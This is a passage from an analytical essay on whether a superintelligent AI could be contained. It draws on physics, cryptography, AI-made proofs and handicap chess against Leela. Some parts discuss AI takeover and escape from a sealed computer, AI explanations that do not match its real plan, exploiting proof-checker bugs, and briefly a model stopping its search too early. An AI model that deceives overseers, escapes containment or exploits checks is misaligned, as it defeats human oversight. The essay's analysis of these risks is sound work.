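It isn't obvious that noise narrows the gap between planners. Suppose a strong planner gets each step of a plan right 95% of the time and a weak one 80% of the time. Over ten steps, the strong planner succeeds about 60% of the time and the weak one about 11%. Now add a one-in-ten chance at each step of an accident that neither could have foreseen. Their chances fall to about 21% and 4%, but the strong planner is still more than five times as likely to succeed. Noise does make long plans unlikely to work for anyone. Over fifty steps with those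 accidents, even the strong planner succeeds less than once in two thousand attempts. Barak and Edelman have a stronger argument if they mean that no one, however clever, should rely on a long plan that cannot be revised.

### What a falling apple reveals

Unlike a pinball player, who knows the rules, an agent that wants to use laws of nature unknown to us has to discover them. Critics doubt that it could do so just by thinking. Yudkowsky's best-known answer is *That Alien Message*, a short story from May 2008.

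In the story, the average person has what would today be an IQ of 140. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one each second, and over about six weeks they transmit about four million bits, which form a picture on a grid 512 cells wide and 256 deep. Scientists have two leading theories: the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space, or it is one step in a pattern that evolves by simple local rules. A second picture starts to arrive ten years later, and its beginning rules out the pattern theory. The third gives scientists information about accelerations, and they have to make major changes to their equations. By the fifth, the pictures look almost exactly as they expected.

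Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using evidence efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might not yet prefer it to Newton's theory. He adds that it might even guess general relativity from the first frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

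The computational physicist who blogs as titotal calculated in 2023 what such frames could show. In Newton's theory all masses attract each other, so two apples in view should pull on one another. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the force is about two trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple about ten billion times harder. In ten seconds the attraction would move each apple about a nanometre. (The essay gives a tenth of that, apparently because it doesn't divide by the apple's mass.) If each pixel of the webcam covered a millimetre, the movement would be a millionth of a pixel.

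The webcam would show two apples falling at the same rate without approaching each other. To someone who had never heard of the Earth, this would look like evidence against mutual attraction. The room might be inside an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything equally. To get Newton's answer, the AI would have to suppose that an unseen object thousands of kilometres away was some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view. Relativity would be even harder to infer, because its classic evidence was a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century and a bending of starlight that astronomers had to photograph during an eclipse.

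titotal also played a trick on readers. The essay invites them to study a picture of an apple and another of some grass, and reveals near the end that both came from computer graphics. The software behind them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so a mind that deduced either from the pictures would have been wrong about the world they came from.

Part of this dispute is about what Yudkowsky claimed. titotal takes him to mean that the AI would give relativity a fairly high probability, but he said only that relativity would be among the hypotheses it considered. That is much easier to defend, since a sufficiently good mathematician could write down relativity without seeing an apple. But if relativity is only one of countless theories that fit the same video frames, an agent has little reason to build anything that depends on it.

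A summary that accompanied LessWrong's later rerun of *That Alien Message* makes the weaker suggestion that one or two frames could reveal principles like Galileo's, such as constant acceleration. Even this is optimistic if the AI has only the apple's position to work from. Two frames give only a speed. The AI would need a third to calculate an acceleration and a fourth to test whether it is constant, because any three positions fit some constant acceleration.

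The end of the story is more realistic about where knowledge comes from. The senders are slow and dim, and humanity, which stands for the AI, secretly sets out to take over their world. Humans, who by then have access to the aliens' internet, read a few of their physics papers and learn far more from the experiments than the aliens had. A real AI would also start with an enormous record of other people's experiments, and titotal agrees that it would be far less constrained than one with two frames. How much undiscovered physics or biology a better reader could find in our existing records is therefore a more important question than what an AI could infer from the apple.

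The work of the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier suggests that the answer varies. In 1846 he used irregularities in the recorded motion of Uranus to work out where an unknown planet should be, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. In 1859 he used the same kind of analysis to identify a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, and again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan. Vulcan does not exist, and general relativity later explained the discrepancy. In both cases the records were good enough to show that something was wrong, but identifying the cause required further observation. A superintelligence might well have thought of general relativity in 1859, but it would still have needed a new observation to decide between that theory and Vulcan.

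### Codes that nobody can prove secure

Cryptography is a good test of how far known rules justify a bound, because a cipher's designers publish all its rules and assume that clever people will try to break it.

Physics rules out breaking a good cipher by trying every key. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values. A conventional computer must use a minimum amount of energy each time it erases a bit, and even at three degrees above absolute zero, erasing one bit per key would take more energy than a hundred million supernovas release. No amount of intelligence will make that feasible. But an attacker who finds a mathematical shortcut doesn't have to try every key.

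Cryptographers would therefore like to prove that no shortcut exists, but they rarely can. A mathematician can prove that a problem is easy by finding one fast method, but proving that it is hard requires ruling out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Anyone who wants to bound a superintelligence's options in a rich domain has a similar task.

The security of public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secrets online, is closely tied to the open problem of whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. If the two classes were the same, there would be a fast method of recovering private keys, since a computer can easily check a key. A proof that any public-key system is secure would therefore also prove that P and NP differ. The question was still open on 28 November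 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) described what a solution could expose, from bank transactions to nuclear secrets. Even a proof that P and NP differ would not show that public-key encryption is secure, because a problem can be hard in its worst cases and easy in the cases a cipher uses.

People trust public-key systems mainly because attacks on them have failed. In the blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer points out that these systems depend on only a handful of problems that experts believe to be hard, and that too few people have worked on those problems for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

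The post responded to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). HAWK, a proposed digital signature system designed to resist quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review when the model Claude Mythos Preview attacked it. The model worked for 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. The researcher who supervised it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

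HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited, and the resulting attack halved the effective key strength. For the smallest version, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security, but HAWK would then lose most of its appeal.

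The experts' estimate of HAWK's strength was badly wrong, but the attack is poor evidence for strong uncontainability, because the human reviewers had overlooked an option they were able to understand. Earlier research had proved that a symmetry of this kind would permit an attack, and had left open only whether anyone could find one. An expert who saw the plan beforehand would have had good reason to expect it to work. The blog's author stresses that the attack used well-known tools and required no fundamentally new mathematics. The attack also came with code that recovers keys, so others can easily check it.

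Anthropic's other main result was an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten. The model's early runs ended with the conclusion that there was nothing easy to find. After a researcher told it several times to look for something new, it found a method 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The attack is still impractical because it requires 2^105 chosen messages, which would take a machine encrypting a trillion per second more than a trillion years. The early runs had stopped too soon, at a limit that wasn't real, but the full cipher was never in danger.

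A bound can also fail in theory but still hold in practice. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which says that the time any method needs to solve a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Solving the puzzle means finding values for the variables that satisfy a list of conditions. Researchers used the hypothesis for decades to argue that many other problems were hard. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI disproved it in October with a computer-checked proof. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the new method is an ordinary exhaustive search on any puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 variables, which is more than any computer could store.

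The following month Anthropic released a quantum attack on structured lattices, the kind used in the new encryption standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), the attack beats older ones only for lattices far larger than those in the standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, estimates that even the smallest standard versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break. The group expects the attack to improve but doesn't know whether improvements will ever threaten the standards. It also reports some evidence that the bounds are real, since Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Failed attacks attract less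 attention than successful ones, and CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they tried and how hard they tried.

The public knows least about the most serious finding. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found flaws in cryptographic methods the internet relies on while testing its own unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they "have always existed". The companies say that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected because they rely on different mathematics, that there is no immediate threat to the public, and that the findings are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. Two days before the statement, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quoted a senior British official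 who called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms in current use.

Anyone who treated those algorithms as a firm limit on what an attacker could do was therefore wrong, but outsiders can't judge by how much because the companies have named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. Outsiders also can't tell whether experts would have recognised the attacks as promising before seeing them work, as they could have with HAWK. Until someone publishes the details, the announcement is strong evidence that people overestimate how well they know such limits, but it is not evidence for or against strong uncontainability.

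A few ciphers do come with a proof of security. In a one-time pad, the sender combines each letter of a message with a random letter from a key that is as long as the message and never reused. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that an eavesdropper learns nothing about the message's content from the encrypted text, even with unlimited computing power. During the Second World War, a Soviet factory printed some pages of its pads twice. This violated the proof's condition that keys are never reused, and American codebreakers went on to read parts of thousands of secret messages.

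### "Bounded, therefore harmless"

Defenders of uncontainability have a general reply to arguments from limits, which is that something can be bounded and still be dangerous. Arbital's page on "harmless supernova" fallacies describes arguments that would prove even an exploding star harmless. In the one called "bounded, therefore harmless", someone argues that a supernova can't be infinitely energetic, since that would violate the laws of physics, so a flame-retardant jumpsuit is enough protection. The premise is true, but a finite amount of energy can still be far more than a jumpsuit can withstand.

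The reply works against anyone who argues that because an AI cannot do everything, people can handle what it does. Heninger's pinball example shows that a superintelligence has limits, but a mind that can't predict the thirteenth bounce might still outwit everyone at everything else. titotal avoids this fallacy, concluding that intelligence is "not magic" and needs suitable observations, but doubting that anyone will find the limits of a two-frame AI very reassuring.

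However, a bad argument can still have a true conclusion. Someone could argue that a flame-retardant jumpsuit will protect its wearer from a candle because a candle isn't infinitely hot. The reasoning is as bad as in the supernova version, but the jumpsuit would protect the wearer. We laugh at the supernova version because astronomers have measured supernovas, and nobody has a comparable measurement for superintelligence. A defender who picks the supernova as the comparison has assumed that the limit on intelligence is very high, which is the point in dispute.

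Arbital lists several related fallacies. In "continuous, therefore harmless", someone argues that because temperature rises smoothly, with no point at which things become "super" hot, slightly better versions of existing heat-resistant materials will always be enough. In "undefinable, therefore harmless", someone notes that people in Greenland and people at the equator disagree about what counts as warm, and concludes that the idea of a supernova is confused. Critics who make too much of the vagueness of "intelligence" risk the same mistake, since something can be hard to define and still do great damage.

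A limit is reassuring only if the feared outcome would require exceeding it. The boxed AI very probably could not end the world by planning a change in someone's tone of voice, because the plan needs far longer forecasts than chaos allows. But no known law of physics comes close to preventing an AI from stealing money by breaking into computers. Most fears about superintelligence fall somewhere between these cases, and to assess them, someone would have to work out both the limit and what the feared outcome requires.

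Engineers can sometimes impose limits that nature doesn't. If people ask an AI ten questions and let it answer only yes or no, it has 1,024 possible sets of answers, and they could decide in advance how to respond to each. But the AI might affect the world in ways the designers never considered, like the evolved clock circuit that became a radio. Arbital discusses how confident anyone could reasonably be, under the best conditions, that they had contained an AI in a sealed computer with no rich channel to the outside, and gives 20% and 80% as possible answers without choosing between them.

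## Whether any useful idea lies beyond human understanding

People who kept an AI in a sealed computer and read all its proposals would still have to understand them. Arbital discusses whether some useful domains are beyond human understanding, so that a superintelligence could not explain its methods to us even after we had seen them work. It compares us to a chimpanzee looking at an air conditioner.

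People can fail to recognise that an idea would work until they see it in action. They may understand it once someone supplies the missing facts, or they may never understand it, however well it is explained. The air conditioner example shows only that people can fail to recognise an idea in advance, so it is not evidence that there are ideas we could never understand.

How many ideas count as "never understood" depends on what understanding requires. An article in Mind Matters (2020) calls an AI's decision incomprehensible if no human can completely understand a fully accurate explanation of it. By that standard a modern processor is incomprehensible, since nobody can take in a complete account of its billions of transistors, yet engineers understand processors well enough to design the next one. To judge an AI's plan, people would need to grasp why it should work and what else it would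 do. That takes more than a vague summary, but less than the complete understanding in the article's definition. The article also points out that an AI that made only easily explained decisions would sometimes have to pass over the best one.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. The Deep Dish's review of the book summarises his view that a creature either can create explanations or cannot, and that if it can, there is no limit to what it can explain.

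Deutsch bases his argument on computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that could carry out any calculation that any other computer could, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow the same rules, so a person could also run, if only slowly, any routine that runs in the mind of an alien or an AI. Deutsch grants that other minds may be faster or remember more, but thinks we can make up the difference with machines. Any idea we still could not understand would, he argues, have to lie outside scientific explanation, and he regards belief in such ideas as an appeal to the supernatural. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, on the blog Fallible Pieces, quotes his conclusion that "there can be only one type of person: universal explainers".

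But running a program is different from understanding what it does. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook for manipulating the characters. People outside the room take him for a fluent speaker, but he does not know what the characters mean. Someone who worked through a superintelligence's program by hand would be in the same position, and Arbital dismisses this kind of "understanding" as trivial. Deutsch's argument does not depend on it either. The Deep Dish remarks that universal computation is necessary but not sufficient, since even a Game Boy has it.

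Deutsch therefore needs the further claim that a mind able to follow some explanations can follow all of them. Turing's result does not imply this. The main evidence for it is that people whose ancestors had no use for atoms or galaxies have learned a great deal about both. But a species with a permanent blind spot might have an equally impressive record, because it would not know which subjects it had missed.

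The charge of supernaturalism is weaker. A dog cannot learn what a prime number is, but there is nothing supernatural about prime numbers. Deutsch would reply that dogs cannot explain anything, whereas humans have crossed the one threshold that matters. But the dispute is about whether there is only one. Someone who believes in a second threshold may be mistaken, but is claiming only that some minds can follow a natural explanation that human minds cannot.

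### Closed minds and notebooks

The philosopher Colin McGinn defended the possibility that some ideas lie beyond human understanding in a 1989 paper, *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* In his terms, a mind is "cognitively closed" to a property if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp that property. Monkeys are closed to much that humans understand. McGinn argued that humans are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. We know consciousness only through introspection and the brain only through our senses, and he thought that no concept we could form from either source would connect the two. He also insisted that the missing property is entirely natural, and that a differently built mind might find the explanation easy.

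Daniel Dennett objected that monkeys cannot even understand a question about electrons, whereas we understand the question about consciousness perfectly well. This is a real difference, but we might understand a question and still be unable to follow its answer, which might be a million pages long. Dennett's objection also leaves out questions we cannot ask.

Other philosophers reply that McGinn considered only the unaided brain. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who uses a notebook to look up what other people would remember, and argued that the notebook is part of his mind. Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry argued in 2017 that an idea we cannot grasp intuitively may still be accessible to us. For example, nobody can picture a ten-dimensional cube, but a student can work out that it has 1,024 corners.

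Writing and notation let people understand things they otherwise could not. They work by breaking an idea into steps small enough for a person to follow, and no one has shown that every useful idea can be broken up this way. McGinn's case doesn't settle the question either, because even if consciousness is beyond human understanding, that is little evidence that there are ideas in engineering or persuasion that an AI could use but humans could not understand.

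### Explanations that take too long

Deutsch's argument assumes unlimited time, and working through a computation by hand can take far longer than a human life. A language model with 100 billion parameters does roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word it produces. A person doing one operation every ten seconds, day and night, would need about 63,000 years to produce the first one.

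More generally, some mathematical statements that fit comfortably in a book must be provable, yet have even their shortest proof be too long for any human to read in a lifetime. Suppose a computer could calculate, for any statement, a maximum length for its shortest proof, if it has one. The computer could then find out whether the statement is provable by trying every string of symbols up to that length. Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no computer can do this for every statement, so no computer can calculate such a maximum for every statement either.

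Those proofs would be long for an AI too, though it could read more of them than we could. The limit also applies only to a fixed set of axioms. Kurt Gödel pointed out in 1936 that stronger axioms can make some proofs enormously shorter, which fits Deutsch's view that better ideas make hard things easier to explain. Nobody knows whether any statement useful to people has only enormous proofs.

Even if Deutsch is right about what humans can understand in principle, an AI could still be incomprehensible to everyone who has to make decisions about it. An explanation that takes twenty years to understand is hardly more useful than no explanation to someone who must approve or reject a plan this week.

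### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

A chess experiment gives Deutsch some support. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract new ideas from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that mastered chess by playing against itself (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023; journal version in *PNAS*, 2025). They looked for patterns in the program's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from inferior ones. They kept patterns that were more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games and that a weaker neural network could learn from examples.

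Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions. All four improved. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may encode chess knowledge that humans lack, but that this knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp".

The experiment had only four players, and people tend to improve at a type of puzzle with practice. The selection of concepts is a bigger problem for the general conclusion, because the researchers kept only those that another network could learn, which removed the ones most likely to be unteachable. The experiment is good evidence that experts can learn some of a superhuman player's ideas, but it doesn't show what share they can learn. The grandmasters also didn't have to understand everything AlphaZero knew to improve.

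### Believing a proof before understanding it

In 2026 AI systems produced proofs faster than mathematicians could read them. Many came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The user writes a statement and its proof in Lean's language, and a core program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. No researcher can personally check every result. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this the "trust bottleneck," and Lean was meant to relieve it.

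The polynomial Hirsch conjecture shows how people use such a check. A polytope is a flat-sided shape, like a cube, in any number of dimensions. On a cube, the shortest walk along the edges between opposite corners covers three edges. The conjecture held that, for any polytope, the number of edges in the shortest walk between any two corners is at most some fixed polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, the mathematician Gil Kalai (2026) recalls running an open online collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove it. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a disproof, along with a proof of the sunflower conjecture, the subject of Kalai's other such project.

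In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts believed the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture without having looked at it, because it came with a Lean certificate. Huiberts could still explain what followed from it. The simplex method, a standard way of finding the best plan under a list of constraints, is traditionally described as a walk from corner to corner of a polytope, and in that form it cannot be fast in every case. Huiberts adds that the practical effect is small, since real software doesn't stick to that description and the smallest polytope in the disproof has about 10^(10^19) dimensions. Experts can thus use a theorem and judge its importance without knowing why it is true, provided they understand the statement.

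Understanding the statement of a theorem can itself take work. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. In this version, no natural numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is at least 3, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3. An expert would spot that error in two lines of code, but in the Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest ones. Of the 290 papers with Lean code that OpenAI released in October, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem.

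The checker might also be wrong. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs that AI models helped people find in Lean's kernel and other checkers, and the worry that an AI might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof. Breitner had not seen an AI do this unless someone asked it to. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains that users can now run a proof through four additional checkers, including one that Claude wrote under Breitner's supervision and proved consistent.

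These precautions soon faced a hard test. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how closely the primes follow a simple statistical pattern. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted it. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis for Lean's standard library, so that was not in doubt either. Mathematicians therefore knew that the most famous conjecture in their subject was true, but hardly any of them could have explained why.

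In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight, which would disqualify Alpöge's code. This is partly a disagreement about a word, but they are right that a certificate does not supply an explanation. An explanation may also fail to match the certificate. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. A reader could be convinced by the written proof and learn nothing about why the Lean version passed. Similarly, an AI could give people an explanation they understand that does not match its actual plan.

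### Weeks, months or years

How long it takes to understand an AI's result varies greatly. Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when certain algebraic transformations are reversible, fits in one post on X, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians had already checked the argument and written a companion paper explaining it. The counterexample surprised experts, who had long believed the conjecture, but they soon understood it.

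Other results took more work. In September the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had spent the past few weeks putting AI-assisted arguments about fluid equations into acceptable form. Buckmaster explained some of the key ideas to Tao over the phone. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, written the day the Riemann proof came out, Tao (2026) ranked three new results by how well people had "digested" them. The first, on fluids without friction, had a readable proof. The second, on fluids with friction, had a broadly clear strategy but still needed a properly written paper. The Riemann proof came last. Tao expected it to take some time to digest, though its human author could help.

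Nobody fully understood the AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in early December, but it was only two weeks old then, so this is no evidence that nobody ever will. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, forecasts that reconstructing its ideas "will probably take years", since human mathematicians "move only at biological speeds". Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a prose version would run to about 60,000 pages. At ten pages a day, reading it would take more than sixteen years. But Alpöge bets that most of it is unnecessary, and first proofs are often much longer than later ones.

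Some problems that seem deep may have easy solutions that people overlooked but could understand. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that a problem's reputation for difficulty can discourage people from trying it, and guessed that language models will keep finding "easy" solutions to "hard" problems.

The number of results may be a bigger obstacle to human understanding than the difficulty of any single idea. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, from the committee of a leading conference in theoretical computer science, warns that AI makes it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. The committee now requires a video in which an author explains the paper. STOC's last two conferences had about 800 submissions each, and the public list shows 1,665 for 2027. On 5 December Fakti.bg's *Модел на OpenAI реши 50-годишен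 проблем по информатика* reported that researchers had found, in an OpenAI paper on multiplying matrices, what is probably a major result about logic circuits. OpenAI had not announced it as a separate discovery. If AIs produce ideas faster than people can absorb them, the backlog will grow even if people could understand every idea in it.

### Why a plan is harder to check than a proof

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case for people who must rely on ideas they don't understand. They can state exactly what they want proved, a computer can check the whole argument before anyone uses it, and a failed check does no harm. An attack on a cipher is similar, since anyone can see whether it recovers the key.

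To get a comparable certificate for a new factory or vaccine plan, someone would have to define success and unacceptable harm in code, which is much harder than stating the Riemann hypothesis. They would also need a model of everything the plan might affect. Lean could then certify that the plan works in the model, but not that the model matches the world.

People use things they don't understand. Surgeons began using ether as an anaesthetic in the 1840s, and scientists still disagree about exactly how general anaesthetics work. But surgeons could try ether on one patient at a time and see within hours whether the patient woke up. Trials are less reliable when the harm comes late or falls on someone nobody is watching. Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a safe sedative, but doctors did not establish until late 1961 that it caused severe birth defects.

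Trials help least with plans that people can carry out only once or that could do irreversible harm. People could refuse any such plan that they did not understand well enough to judge. They would then reject some good plans, and a competitor with lower standards might adopt those and get ahead. The rule would also apply only to plans that an AI submitted for approval.

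## What games show about superior intelligence

Chess and Go meet the conditions for a fair test of skill, and the best programs at both are far stronger than any person, so researchers can observe what happens when people face a much better opponent.

### Sure of the result, unsure of the move

Chess players measure skill with a rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, which predicts results from the difference between two ratings. If one player is rated d points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 1/2, is

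E = 1 / (1 + 10^(-d/400)).

For equal players, the rating gap d is 0 and the expected score E is 1/2. When d is 400, 10^(-d/400) is 0.1, so E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Over a hundred games the stronger player should score about 91 points, perhaps from 85 wins, 12 draws and 3 losses. A gap of 800 rating points raises the expected score to 0.99.

The formula uses only past results, not moves, so someone who had never seen a chessboard could use it to forecast that a club player will lose to a leading engine. This forecast is an everyday example of Vingean uncertainty.

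Strong players can predict an engine's next move better than the RandomBlue example implies. In studies that compare elite players' moves with an engine's first choice, the two match somewhat more than half the time. If a grandmaster had a 55% chance of guessing each of the engine's moves, and the guesses were independent, the chance of guessing forty in a row would be about one in 24 billion. Yet the grandmaster could still be almost certain of losing.

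### Playing without a rook

Handicap games are more informative than games on equal terms, which the engine nearly always wins. An AI that turned against people would presumably start with fewer resources than they have, and handicap games show how large a disadvantage skill can overcome.

Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, is a free program that learned chess by AlphaZero's method. Volunteers have trained versions of it to give odds, which means starting without a knight, a rook or a queen. The previous best result by a program giving knight odds to grandmasters in fairly slow games was Komodo Dragon's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports how far Leela surpassed that in an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds bots on computers at home, gives the results of three matches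 against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). The newest figures come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Lichess is a free website where anyone can play the bots.

| Leela gives | Time per player | Opponent | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
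| Knight | 15 min + 10 s a move | Lenderman, 2024 | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | Blitz | Nakamura, 2025 | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | 3 min + 2 s a move | Nakamura, 2025 | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s a move | Top-50 grandmasters, average rating 2714, 2025 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 90 min + 30 s a move | Club players to international masters, average rating 2166, 2025 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
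| Queen for a knight | 3 min + 1 s a move | Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | Lost 14–20 |
| Queen | Bullet (faster than blitz) | Nakamura, 2025 | Drawn match |

Xiong's win was exceptional. Kaufman had offered $300 to the first titled player to beat the bot over thirty consecutive games. Grandmasters and international masters, who rank just below them, played more than 400 games at the slower of two speeds, and only Xiong finished ahead. His blitz rating is above 2700, and even he had a losing record on his first day. Beating the bot took more than 70 moves on average.

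People do much better against Leela when they have time to think. In Jerusalem, Leela scored 22 points out of 31, or 71%. Elo's formula puts a player with that score 155 points above the field, so without a rook Leela played at a rating of about 2320. Against the leading grandmasters at blitz, it performed at about 2910. Slower play therefore gave the humans an advantage of nearly 600 points, though Leela still moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once.

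Leela Chess Zero estimates that in slow games against it, an international master rated about 2400 should break even with an extra rook, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 should break even with an extra knight. Stronger players should win with the same handicaps. In blitz, however, even Nakamura lost heavily with an extra knight. The knight estimate for slow games is less certain than the rook estimate because the tournament included only two games at that handicap.

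Even with an extra rook, players had little room for error. Everyone who won a rook-odds game in Jerusalem had an accuracy of at least 97%, as Lichess scores it with a strong engine, while some players lost with 90% or more. The decisive mistakes came in complicated positions that a master can usually work out given enough time, and were rarely obvious blunders.

This detail limits what the results show about cognitive uncontainability. Leela beat these players with moves they overlooked but could understand, and extra time helped because a player who sees a threat can often stop it. The tenth-century observer, by contrast, could study the drawing of the air conditioner for a year and still not understand how it works. AlphaZero's concepts were harder to spot, but grandmasters learned some of those too. Handicap chess is good evidence that superior skill can make up for a large material disadvantage,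 but not that it does so by means we couldn't recognize.

### Setting traps

A conventional engine is surprisingly bad at giving odds, which means starting the game without some of its pieces. It looks for the move that does best against perfect replies, and a player who is a queen down has no move that wins against them. Suppose Leela can choose between a quiet move, which wins 5% of the time against a certain human, and a trap with one correct answer, which the same human misses 40% of the time. Leela wins if the human misses the answer and is lost otherwise, so the trap is the better choice against this opponent. An engine that assumes perfect replies rates both moves as losing and may well choose the quiet one because it loses more slowly.

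Grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds games, creating and maintaining tension matters much more than playing the best moves, and that the side giving odds must often sacrifice even more material to have a chance of winning. Leela's trainers taught it to do this using games in which one side started a piece down against a network that imitates human play. Kolby Mcgowan, who generates such games, writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the team used to make about 100,000 of them for training and now makes at least 400,000.

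Training did not entirely solve the problem, because Leela also searches ahead. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) tested how the amount of search affected Leela's results when it started without its queen against a fixed opponent. With its ordinary search method, Leela won 23% of games when it examined 100 positions per move and 35% with 800, but only 25% with 20,000. As the search went deeper, it concentrated on the opponent's best replies, so every trap eventually seemed to fail.

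In Joshi's alternative, the search keeps looking for improvements to Leela's own moves as usual, but stops revising the opponent's moves after a set number of visits to a position. From then on, it picks the opponent's replies at random in the proportions it had reached. The imagined opponent therefore keeps making the errors of a player who has thought only briefly, while Leela's own planning gets deeper. With this method, Leela won 37% of games at 100 positions, 58% at 800 and 82% at 20,000. The online bots gained about 150 rating points against humans.

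A commenter under Kaufman's report concluded that the bot wins by playing the "trickiest" move, which would work on people but probably not on other engines. Kaufman disagreed in part, arguing that a player who is behind should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, because it is better to be down 9 to 8 than 5 to 4. Both explanations may be true, but Joshi's figures show that a good model of the opponent's mistakes can help more than a better grasp of chess. An AI that had learned how people err would have a similar advantage in other contests.

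The people who do well against Leela limit its options. In Jerusalem, the five human wins came from simplifying into winning endgames. Another player in Kaufman's discussion, rated about 2080 on Lichess, locked the pawns together and shuffled his king between two squares, in one game until move 125. Playing with an extra rook, he drew five of his fourteen games and lost the other nine. In Arbital's terms, he was making the domain less rich, and it worked better than expected for his rating.

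### Two stones in Go

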